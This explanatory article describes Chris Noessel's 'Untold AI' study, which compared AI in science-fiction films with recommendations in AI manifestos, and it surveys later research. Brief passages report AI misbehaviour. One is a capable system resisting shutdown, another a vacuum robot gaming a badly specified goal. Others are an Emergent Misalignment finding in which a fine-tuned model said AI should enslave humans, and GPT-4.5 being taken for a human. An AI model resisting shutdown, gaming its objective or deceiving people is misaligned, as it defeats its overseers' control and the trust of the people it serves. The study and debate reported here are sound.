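# Chris Noessel's "Untold AI": AI manifestos compared with science fiction

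## Noessel's question and the films he surveyed

*Untold AI* is a 2018 series of blog posts in which the designer Chris Noessel compared screen science fiction with the advice of people who think about artificial intelligence for a living. He wanted to answer the question at the head of his first post: "What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?" His survey covered about 120 films and television shows, the oldest of them *Metropolis* (1927). The advice came from open letters, lists of principles, reports and books that recommend what people should do about AI. Noessel called these documents manifestos and the recommendations he drew from them imperatives.

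Noessel runs the blog Sci-fi interfaces and has worked in interaction design for more than thirty years, according to his Rosenfeld Media biography. He and Nathan Shedroff wrote *Make It So* (2012), a book on what designers can learn from science fiction. At the time of the study he worked at IBM, and Clearleft, a British design firm, listed him as IBM's head of design for the travel and transportation industry. He used an IBM product as one example of useful AI in the posts, where he also disclosed his job and said he did not speak for the company.

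### The workshop at Juvet

In late September 2017 Andy Budd, one of Clearleft's founders, took about 20 people to the Juvet Landscape Hotel in Norway, a filming location for *Ex Machina*. In *Norwegian A.I. Retreat*, Budd (2017) wrote that he hoped for a more realistic picture of AI than the press was offering and a conversation that included more than the usual computer scientists. The guests came from design, the arts, the humanities and academia, and Budd called them interested parties rather than experts. They ran the three days as an unconference, a meeting at which the participants propose the sessions. They published their open questions as the Juvet Agenda, which Noessel later included among the manifestos he compared with science fiction. According to its introduction, reprinted in Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda* (2017), the group left with more questions than answers.

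Noessel proposed a session on "AI Narratives", and eight people took part. They wrote down every AI they could think of from film and television on red sticky notes, with a few checking online lists, and then grouped the notes by theme. Noessel also began a set of yellow notes for what he called "Dire Warnings from the AI community" and started to sort the examples by the plot types in *Save the Cat!*, Blake Snyder's screenwriting manual. The group ran out of time for both, even after doubling the length of the session. Noessel later decided that the plot types were not useful here. Leaving the yellow notes unfinished mattered more, because finding which stories are missing requires something to compare the existing ones with. The finished study uses the manifestos for that comparison.

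### Do films shape what people expect of AI?

Noessel asked the question because he thought science fiction plays an informal and mostly unacknowledged role in setting public expectations of technology. He reasoned that those expectations affect attitudes and conversations, which in turn affect how people behave at work and how they vote. If the films kept telling misleading stories, he thought somebody should ask their makers to consider new ones, though he did not want to turn entertainment into propaganda. Noessel (2020), in *Untold AI video*, made the stronger claim that most people "know" AI through science fiction. He offered this as his own reasoning, without studies to support it. Researchers have studied the early steps in this argument much more closely than the later ones.

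The largest test, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), comes from the University of Texas at Austin. It began with focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff, who watched clips from films such as *Terminator 2* and *Her* and discussed how plausible they were. The groups were not representative, and the researchers used them mainly to write an online questionnaire. They then surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender that roughly followed the census. They hypothesized that people who get their information about AI from entertainment would be more likely to believe that AI can behave as it does on screen, and that people who think entertainment depicts AI accurately would be too.

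The first hypothesis did badly. Respondents who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were respondents who named the news, and by similar margins. The answers also sit awkwardly with Noessel's stronger claim. Respondents could name several sources of information, and 560 of them named entertainment media, which is fewer than half and slightly fewer than the 572 who named the news. (People may of course be poor judges of where their ideas come from.)

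The second hypothesis had more support. Among respondents who thought entertainment realistic about AI, 42% said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, against 15% of those who thought it unrealistic. They were also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance. The gap was small for the belief most typical of films, that AI could take over the world (24% against 19%). Nader and colleagues report this gap as significant, but it would not be significant in a standard test on those two groups alone, and their figure may depend on including the many respondents who had no view on realism. Someone who already expects to befriend a machine may also find *Her* realistic for that reason, and a questionnaire given once cannot separate this from an effect of the film.

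Overall, the American public's views of AI were less extreme than those in American films. When asked what AI can do, 624 respondents chose replacing human jobs and 228 chose taking over the world.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated what people can imagine from what they expect to happen, because films might affect what people imagine without much affecting what they expect. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or engineering. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

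The students easily imagined bad futures, which they drew from films. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. Some had picked up the plots from jokes and memes; one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Their good futures were less developed and mostly about convenience, with robots that wash the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry an "imagination gap". Most students, however, thought the films were exaggerations with some truth in them, and expected the worst scenarios to be a century or two away. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic.

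This was a small sample of young, educated city dwellers, and the percentages would not carry over to a whole population. Noessel's premise was about belief, and both studies found modest evidence of an effect on it. But his question was about stories that nobody tells, and the Budapest interviews support his interest in them, since people had trouble describing a future for which they had no ready-made plot.

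The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, so Noessel's premise may have fitted 2018 better than the years since. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot, in which case putting a neglected warning on screen could backfire.

Neither study measured votes or behaviour at work. The closest thing to such evidence is an anecdote from Nader and colleagues. After the New York police acquired robot dogs in 2020, City Council members who opposed them pointed to the killer machines in "Metalhead", an episode of the anthology series *Black Mirror* that is also on Noessel's list. The contract for the dogs ended in April 2021. The anecdote doesn't show whether the episode changed any minds or just gave the opponents a handy comparison.

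### Which films, and which kinds of AI

To extend the workshop's list, Noessel first had to decide what counted as AI. He used three loose categories rather than a formal definition.

Narrow AI learns and makes decisions within a limited domain and cannot apply its knowledge to a new one. Noessel's real examples were the Roomba vacuum cleaner and self-driving cars, and in 2018 he described this category as the AI of today. General AI, which he regarded as still speculative, thinks roughly like a human and adapts readily to new domains, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Super AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than general AI. Noessel doubted that a proper one had ever appeared on screen, since human characters keep outwitting it, but he thought the defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* came close.

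Noessel treated narrow, general and super AI separately because he thought each called for a different strategy, and so for different stories. In his account, narrow AI gets safer as it gets more intelligent. People can misuse it, but it has no motives of its own. General AI instead gets more dangerous, because it approaches something like sentience and may go on to become super AI. Super AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals or, if its makers set it up well, help end war and disease.

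General AI was by far the most common kind on screen. In the *Untold AI* post on the tone of the shows, Noessel attributed this to the demands of writing. A general AI is another human character with one or two differences. A super AI can anticipate everything the other characters do, which leaves little room for a plot, and a narrow AI often takes more explaining than the story justifies. He admitted that he had probably missed some narrow AI in the background of scenes, but did not think it mattered much because narrow AI already existed, so nobody needed fiction to speculate about it in advance. That reasoning is debatable in a study of public understanding, since people can be just as wrong about a technology they already use.

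Noessel took the titles from the workshop and added those on a Wikipedia list, plus a few more that IMDb tagged with AI as a keyword. He left out technology too mundane to carry much benefit or risk, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*. He also excluded comedies like *Austin Powers*, because it is hard to tell what is a joke and what is part of the fictional world, although he included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an episode of *Rick & Morty*. By the count in *Untold AI*, 103 of the 120 shows were made at least partly in the United States, and Noessel acknowledged a likely bias towards English.

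An entry in Noessel's survey may cover a single *Black Mirror* episode or all of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which he reduced to its android, Data. Five *Terminator* films have an entry each. Every entry counts equally, regardless of how many people saw the film or show or how long the AI is on screen. Noessel acknowledged this, and said that weighting by screen time would give different results but would be far too much work for a hobbyist's blog. The equal weighting is still a weakness, because his premise is about what audiences absorb, and a count of titles measures only what studios have made.

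### From shows to takeaways

Plots cannot be compared directly with recommendations, so Noessel reduced each show to one or more takeaways, meaning what it implies about AI to its audience. He explains in the *Untold AI* post on takeaways that he asked of each show, "What does this show imply that we should do, right now, about AI?"

Noessel set aside what the makers had intended and asked what a viewer could reasonably infer. He argued that if nothing in a story marks its AI as unusual, viewers may take it as typical of AI in general. The computer in *Demon Seed* is evil from start to finish, and no other AI in the film behaves differently, so the takeaway is that AI will be evil. Noessel thought this message was stupid but recorded it anyway. He always drew the takeaway from the whole story rather than from individual machines. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has both a murderous AI and helpful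 ones, and a viewer who sees them together may conclude something that neither would suggest alone, perhaps that designers should build concern for human welfare into an AI's goals.

At Juvet each sticky note could sit in only one cluster. *Person of Interest*, a series about rival surveillance systems, went under the idea that multiple AIs will balance one another, so it could not count towards any other theme. Noessel replaced the clusters with a spreadsheet, with shows as rows and takeaways as columns, so that each show could have as many takeaways as it seemed to support. He dropped clusters that pointed to no course of action, such as AIs that used to be human. Then he went through the shows one at a time, tagging each with the existing takeaways that fitted and adding a new one when none did.

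This produced 35 takeaways. The five most frequent, in order, were:

1. AI will be useful servants.
2. Evil people will use AI for evil ends.
3. AI will seek to subjugate us.
4. AI will deceive us, by pretending to be human, generating fake media or convincing us of its humanity.
5. AI will be "special" citizens, with special jobs or special accommodations.

*Untold AI: Poster* (2018) adds another takeaway to the 35, that AI will enable or require new models of governance. The 35 are not consistent with each other. The takeaway in last place, that AI will not be able to fool us, contradicts the fourth. Most of them are also forecasts, although Noessel's question was about what to do, so a reader has to interpret "AI will seek to subjugate us" further to get a course of action from it. Noessel did the tagging himself and called it "much more of a craft than a science", and a second viewer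 of the same shows might well have come up with a different list.

Noessel planned the study in six steps. The first three were to define his terms, list the shows, and work out the takeaways from them. In the fourth, he read the manifestos for their imperatives. In the fifth, he mapped the takeaways to the imperatives, and in the sixth, he identified the imperatives that no show had addressed and tried to explain why.

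## The documents and how they became one list

For the fourth step of his plan, Noessel needed documents to compare with the films. No single body speaks for AI researchers, so he searched the web and some books for statements by groups that think about AI's future as a whole. In a post of 29 May 2018 on Sci-fi Interfaces, he listed nine of these and asked readers to suggest others. He introduced them as the advice of "the learned people of computer science", though one is a philosopher's book and another is a statement of shared principles from a group of technology companies.

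### Nine manifestos from a small circle

Three of the nine documents came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. The earliest, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is an open letter that called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. More than 11,000 people eventually signed it. The letter is brief and general, but an article of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gives the details. They divided their proposed research into short-term and long-term topics. In the short term, they wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over, lawyers to work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and computer scientists to make AI systems more robust. Their long-term topics included how to build a very capable system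 that would let people switch it off.

The institute's second entry is the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements from a conference in California in January 2017. The organizers polled the participants beforehand and drafted a list from the answers. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, the final list included a point only if 90 percent of the scientists at the conference agreed with it. The principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, and the first makes beneficial intelligence the goal of AI research. The third entry is a web page that explains AI's benefits and risks to general readers and corrects some common myths.

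Another three manifestos came wholly or partly from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a long, often technical book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, and how people might keep control of them or give them acceptable goals. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the same centre, discussed some of the same questions for lay readers in the much shorter *Smarter Than Us* (2014). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Allen and colleagues, 2018) surveys how criminals, governments and others might use AI for digital, physical and political attacks. It was the most recent of the nine manifestos, published three months before Noessel posted his list. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, led by the Oxford centre.

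The shortest entry is probably the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that aims to ensure smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. MIRI also published Armstrong's book.

Seven of the nine documents therefore came from three organizations whose people worked closely together. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the Future of Life Institute's research article, was a fellow at the Oxford centre. Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky signed the open letter, according to CSER's announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). CSER is a Cambridge research centre whose founders also signed the letter.

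The other two documents came from more conventional bodies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American professional society, convened a panel of leading AI researchers in 2008 to consider the long-term future. Its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, published an interim report. The panel was mostly reassuring about the distant future and wanted more work on nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal misuse and legal liability. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in 2016, contributed its tenets. In these the members promise to spread AI's benefits widely, protect privacy and security, and make AI systems understandable to people. (IBM was Noessel's employer.)

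Even these two were linked to the rest through Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. He commissioned the AAAI panel as the society's president, signed the open letter, commented on the research article and helped to launch the Partnership.

Noessel needed only one source to put an imperative on his list, and further sources for it changed nothing, so people behind several documents were not counted several times. This overlap matters more for which subjects reached the list. One of his long-term imperatives is to avoid "mind crimes", Bostrom's term for harm to conscious minds that exist only as computer simulations. It has the same standing on the list as managing the loss of jobs, although far fewer people have worried about it.

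### What the selection left out

Russell and colleagues mention several documents and projects that Noessel could have used. One is the Principles of Robotics, which a group convened by a British research council published in 2011. Another is Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz (2014) described as growing out of the AAAI panel. They also cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued for banning autonomous weapons.

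Many other documents of this kind existed by 2018. The AI Now Institute in New York had published two reports on bias, labour and accountability, the engineering society IEEE had circulated long draft guidelines on ethical design, and several governments had issued reports or strategies. None of Noessel's nine documents came from a government, trade union or civil rights group, and every organization behind them is based mainly in the United States or Britain.

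Noessel's list does include imperatives on bias, privacy, criminal justice and jobs, the usual concerns of the missing groups, but it covers them briefly. One entry reads only "Specifically fair criminal justice", while verifying, validating, securing and controlling an AI system each have a separate entry. A list that started from AI Now's reports would probably have given more space to the missing groups' concerns and less to these technical ones.

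The documents also differ greatly in length and authority. Noessel recorded only whether a manifesto contained a given imperative. A mission statement has room for one or two imperatives, while a book like *Superintelligence* has room for dozens, so a missing tag for MIRI is very weak evidence of what its staff thought. Bostrom also spent much of his book analysing possibilities, and a reader has to judge which of them amount to advice. On the poster that sums up the study, Noessel drew each manifesto at a size that reflects how many imperatives it contains, which depends partly on the document's length and whether it was written as a list.

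Noessel's yes-or-no tags also don't show how many people agreed with a recommendation. An Asilomar principle, which nearly everyone at the conference supported, is tagged the same way as an argument in *Superintelligence*, which needed only Bostrom's support.

### Google and the Juvet Agenda

Noessel added two more manifestos for the poster in July 2018. One was Google's AI Principles, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had published a month earlier, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

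The Juvet Agenda, the set of open questions from the Norwegian retreat, had been available since October 2017. Noessel had left it out of the original nine because he was one of its main contributors. He wrote in the *Untold AI* post on the manifestos that including it would have looked like inserting his own thoughts into an analysis he wanted to keep more objective.

*AI and the Juvet Agenda* (Follett, 2017) divides the Agenda into four areas. They cover who controls AI and holds power through it, whether AI systems are unbiased, transparent and authentic, how AI affects the well-being of people and societies, and what people might do about these issues. Budd's account of the retreat describes the discussions behind the Agenda in more detail. The participants worried about mass underemployment, and about dull jobs in which people would watch over machines and step in only when something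 went wrong. They discussed bias in training data, which is harder to detect than an error in code, and asked whether a superintelligence would deserve rights. They also asked whether being rude to a voice assistant makes people ruder to each other. One participant had started talking to their partner in the tone they used for Alexa.

When Noessel added the Agenda, he found that it was "the most-connected manifesto of the lot". He was pleased, and repeated that he had helped to write it. He did not explain exactly what he had counted. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the group at Juvet had been discussing stories about AI, among other things, and Noessel knew the Agenda better than he knew the other manifestos. Turning open questions into recommendations for a list of imperatives also gives the compiler more freedom than working from numbered principles would.

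The Agenda also led Noessel to add an entry on new models of governance, both as an imperative and as a takeaway from the films. He then found a fair number of films that fitted it. None of the other documents had prompted him to go back to the films and look for a match.

At least one participant, the designer Cennydd Bowles, doubted that the retreat should produce a manifesto. In *The weirding of design*, he wrote that he was tired of the rush to release yet another code of ethics, and that twenty people could not reach consensus on AI in two and a half days. He thought that art and speculative prototypes would contribute more. The Agenda partly meets his objection because it consists of questions without answers. Noessel's method removes that advantage by turning the questions into imperatives.

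### How the merging worked

Noessel began with an imperative in one manifesto and tagged it with that source. He then checked the other manifestos and added a tag for each one that had a similar imperative. After doing this for all the manifestos, he sorted the results by time horizon. His published list, which predates the two additions, has 48 entries, counting sub-entries separately.

- **General imperatives** (23 entries) apply for as long as AI exists. AI must be free from bias, for example, and it must be accountable, so that a person can appeal to a human against its decisions.
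- **Short-term imperatives** (17 entries) include managing the labour markets that AI upsets, designing AI to augment people rather than replace them, and writing suitable liability law.
- **Long-term imperatives** (8 entries) mostly become relevant once general AI exists. Apart from avoiding mind crimes, they include building several superintelligences that balance one another.

Noessel credited the Asilomar conference for the distinction between short and long term, though Russell and colleagues had already used the same two headings. His sorting is a little erratic. He classed "AGI's goals must be aligned with ours" as general, although artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not exist, and put reliability under long-term, although passengers in a self-driving car need it straight away. This does little harm to the study, because matching the imperatives with the films does not depend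 on the time horizons, and Noessel later regrouped the imperatives by theme.

Noessel called the whole procedure "lossy compression", the method that file formats such as JPEG use to save space by discarding detail. He said that it was not scientific and that his interpretations were open to debate. He also expected the list to need some cleaning up, and invited readers to suggest imperatives to combine or split.

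### What the merging kept and lost

Some recommendations reached Noessel's list almost intact. All four high-level recommendations from Brundage and colleagues have a recognizable counterpart there. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously. They also wanted the field to borrow good practice from areas with more experience of technology that can both help and harm, such as computer security, and to bring a wider range of people into the discussion. Noessel's version of the third, "We should adopt dual-use patterns from other mature domains", is accurate but hard to understand without the original.

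In other cases a few missing words change the meaning. The second Asilomar principle, as quoted in a California resolution on LegiScan, is that investments in AI should come with "funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". The nearest entry on Noessel's list is "We must fund AI research". Under the principle, some of the money already going into AI should be used to make the results beneficial. A government could satisfy Noessel's version by funding only research on more powerful systems.

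The four technical terms in the research article are worth following more closely, because Noessel kept all four names.

| Term | Russell and colleagues | Noessel |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?") | "Make sure it does what we want it to do" |
| Validity | Ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour ("Did I build the right system?") | "Make sure it does not do what we don't want it to do" |
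| Security | Prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorized parties | "Inaccessible to malefactors" |
| Control | Keep meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?") | People can correct or unplug it "without retaliation" |

Noessel's wording preserves the idea of security well, but makes verification and validity nearly the same thing. For Russell and colleagues, verifying a system means proving a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still cause harm if the assumptions φ are false in the real world, or if the requirements ψ poorly describe what people want.

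The paper's example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. The robot passes verification because it meets its requirement, but it fails validity because the requirement is wrong. By Noessel's definitions it fails both, since it isn't doing what its owner wants and is doing something its owner doesn't want. A film about a machine that malfunctions tells a different story from one about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal, but the two are hard to tell apart using the compressed list.

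Noessel merged two control problems into one. In the short term, Russell and colleagues were concerned with how a car or a weapon hands control back to a person. In the long term, they worried that a capable system would avoid shutdown because it couldn't finish its task once switched off. The phrase "without retaliation" fits only the long-term problem.

Sometimes a question in a source seems to have become a demand in Noessel's list. Russell and colleagues asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban would be enforceable. The Asilomar principles say only that countries should avoid an arms race in them. Noessel's list includes "Specifically banning autonomous weapons". He may have found firmer support elsewhere among the nine documents, but neither of these two calls for a ban.

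The entry on new metrics may be even further from its source. The closest passage in the research article recommends that researchers look for better economic measures, because those such as GDP per person might not capture the gains and losses of a heavily automated economy. Noessel asks for new ways to measure AI's effects and capabilities, and he explained in a later post that the purpose was to show when AI "is trending in dangerous ways".

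The merging also hides disagreement, most clearly in the case of the AAAI panel. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of human control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* because he thought they deserved serious attention. Noessel drew on both documents for a single list, which has entries on aligning general AI and balancing superintelligences but doesn't show that one of its sources considered these problems remote. The panel did support more research on the subject, though, so it disagreed with Bostrom more about the odds than about what to do.

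Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's view that science fiction writers, along with futurists and the general public, tended to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook the opportunities and problems of ordinary AI applications. This came close to answering Noessel's question nine years before he asked it, but it was an observation about stories rather than a recommendation, so it had no obvious place on a list of imperatives.

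### What has changed since

Some of these positions were already old when Noessel collected them. About five years after the panel met, its co-chair Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the members had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

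A later AAAI presidential panel, on the future of AI research, reported in March 2025. It treated safety and ethics as research areas in their own right. The panel was still cautious about general AI, and about three quarters of the researchers who answered its survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce it.

In February 2025, Google dropped from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. If someone repeated Noessel's exercise now, Google's principles would give much weaker support to the imperative on autonomous weapons.

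Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. It has since called for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research in its 2015 letter, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Noessel's 48 entries include no proposal to stop or pause development, and at least one, "We should encourage innovation (not stifle)", suggests the opposite.

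## How the list was matched with the films, and what was left over

In the fifth step, Noessel tagged each of the 35 takeaways from the films with every related imperative from the manifestos, which had yielded 48. His example in the *Untold AI* post on the manifestos is "AI will seek to subjugate us", which he tied to the imperatives on validity and on aligning general AI's goals with human ones. A machine that enslaves its makers is doing something they don't want, and its goals conflict with theirs.

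"Related" is a loose test, since nobody in the story has to follow the imperative or even know about it. A film about a tyrannical computer counts as a story about aligned goals because it shows what could happen without them. An imperative also needs only one match, so a takeaway from a single show counts as much as a takeaway from twenty. In principle, the unmatched imperatives should be ones that the films barely touch.

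### What Noessel set aside

Before matching, Noessel gave two imperatives a "pass", meaning he didn't mind whether films showed them. One was to create only beneficial intelligence, because science fiction can also be useful when it illustrates dangers. The other was the need for good tools for designing AI, because he thought design work made poor cinema, though he said Tony Stark, the inventor in the Marvel films, barely qualified as an exception. He also gave two takeaways a pass. He thought the manifestos' overall goals already implied that AI will be a useful servant, and he took it as given that AI will be replicable, so that copying could turn a small problem into a large one.

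He also dismissed any takeaway that was a myth, as defined by the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. According to that page, fear of machines turning evil distracts from the real danger, which is a very competent system with the wrong goals. Such a system could do harm without malice, just as people can flood an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. The page also lists the focus on robots as a misconception, since a superhuman system could do great harm with only an internet connection. About 74% of the AIs in Noessel's survey were robots.

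Because Noessel relied on the institute, he didn't have to decide for himself what was false. But three of his nine manifestos also came from the institute, so its views influenced both the list of recommendations and the choice of which film ideas to dismiss. The institute's page is also specifically about risk. On it, the institute argues that a driverless car is equally dangerous whether or not it has experiences, and calls consciousness an interesting mystery in its own right. This is not evidence against a film in which a machine becomes conscious.

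These exclusions made little difference to the results. Noessel did not say which takeaways he had dismissed as myths, and an obvious candidate, "AI will be evil", is later listed among the unmatched ones. Three of the four items he had passed over also appear in his final lists.

After tagging, Noessel used the spreadsheet's formatting to highlight everything that had no match. He called the takeaways with no related imperative "pure fiction". The imperatives with no related takeaway were the untold stories he was looking for. He kept the spreadsheet open to additions. Adding shows could only shorten the list of untold imperatives, and adding manifestos could only lengthen it.

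### The pure-fiction takeaways

Noessel recommended that people stop telling the pure-fiction stories, or at least teach audiences to recognize them. He suggested four reasons why the manifesto writers weren't interested in these stories, but called the reasons educated guesses and invited the writers to correct him.

| Noessel's reason | Takeaways |
|---|---|
| General AI is still a long way off | AI will be regular citizens; AI will be "special" citizens |
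| AI will mostly be what people program it to be | AI will be evil; AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions; AI will want to become human; AI will be too human; AI will learn to value life; copying human minds will have unintended effects |
| Some stories are really about people | AI will not be able to fool us; humans will willingly replicate themselves as AI |
| Some things go without saying | AI will be replicable, amplifying any problems |

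Noessel gave the total as 12, but the post lists only these 11. The missing one may be "AI will be useful servants". He had passed it before the matching, so it probably had no tags in the spreadsheet, and it would fit well among the things that go without saying.

The label "pure fiction" is misleading, because a takeaway could receive it without being false. Noessel conceded that the takeaway about replicability was "kind of true", and he called the questions behind the two on citizenship good and even important. These three takeaways are on the list because he found no related recommendation in his nine documents.

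### Was general AI a long way off?

Noessel set aside the citizenship takeaways because, by what he called "current consensus", general AI was still far away. He thought the questions of whether an AI is a person and what people might owe it would have no concrete relevance until general AI was close.

The page he had used to define myths reports a poll of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Their median guess for human-level AI was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that nobody knew. The page therefore doesn't support the idea of a consensus. Noessel's view was common, though. As late as 2020, the median forecast for general AI on one online forecasting platform was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By February 2026, forecasters on the same platform gave a 25% chance of general AI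 by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

Other forecasts from 2026 are further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI systems that outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

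At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast appeared in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main new evidence was an estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be held back in other fields, for example because data are harder to collect in them.

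The 2050 figure may well be too late. The same panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more. Neither finding proves that general AI is imminent, but the claim that it is "a long way off" is now disputed and no longer a good reason to leave a subject out.

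Researchers have begun to study the welfare of AI systems without waiting for general AI. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future. They recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Anthropic started a research programme on AI welfare in 2025, and later that year it gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Also in 2025, however, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that there was no evidence that AI was conscious and that companies should avoid building systems that seem to be. In 2024, Utah passed a law that bars the state from granting AI legal personhood.

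Nobody has shown that any existing system is conscious, but Noessel's test requires only that a recommendation and a takeaway concern the same thing. A document from either side of this dispute would therefore match the citizenship takeaways. Even his 2018 list had an imperative to avoid mind crimes, which makes sense only if artificial minds can be wronged. He could have connected it to the "special" citizens takeaway, which he illustrated with two of the robot hosts from *Westworld*, a series about a theme park whose guests abuse them.

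### Programmed or trained

Six of the 11 takeaways are on the list because Noessel thought AI would mostly be what people programmed it to be. Accidental sentience particularly annoyed him, as in *Electric Dreams*, where spilled champagne helps bring a home computer to life. Accidental sentience was the tenth most common takeaway in the survey, and the films that used it averaged 42% from critics on the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

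Noessel was right about the champagne, but "programmed" poorly describes how developers make today's language models. They train a model on a vast amount of text and then reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing its goals into code, and the results can surprise them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers could trace this behaviour to the training, unlike the motiveless evil of the Master Control Program in *Tron*. Still, AI researchers now study AI that turns malicious without anyone intending it.

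The takeaway that AI will learn to value life, as in *Chappie*, has a similar problem. Noessel called it the worst of all, because developers would program in good goals from the start instead of waiting for a machine to find people lovable. Developers try to give models good values deliberately, but largely through human writing and feedback, which is closer to learning from people than he expected.

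His objection to "AI will not be able to fool us" has held up better. He called this belief narcissism and expected fakes to become indistinguishable from reality. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

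### The untold imperatives

For the other list, Noessel dropped the division by time horizon and sorted the imperatives into five groups by theme. His lists from June 2018 give these counts:

| Group | Matched | Untold |
|---|---|---|
| We should build the right AI | 11 | 7 |
| We should build the AI right | 2 | 7 |
| We must manage the risks involved | 8 | 6 |
| We must monitor AIs | 1 | 1 |
| We must encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 |
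| Total | 22 | 25 |

The table leaves out "We must create effective public policy", a heading that Noessel printed on both sides because only some of the entries under it had a match. He gave the totals as 22 matched and 27 untold, which add up to 49. There were only 48 imperatives, so he probably counted the heading twice. Counted the same way, the printed lists have 23 matched and 26 untold, so he may also have moved one imperative to the matched side after counting.

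The *Untold AI* poster from July 2018 lists 29 untold imperatives. The increase may come from the two manifestos Noessel had added by then, but the only new imperative he named, on governance, had a match. In all of the June counts, slightly more than half of the imperatives had no match.

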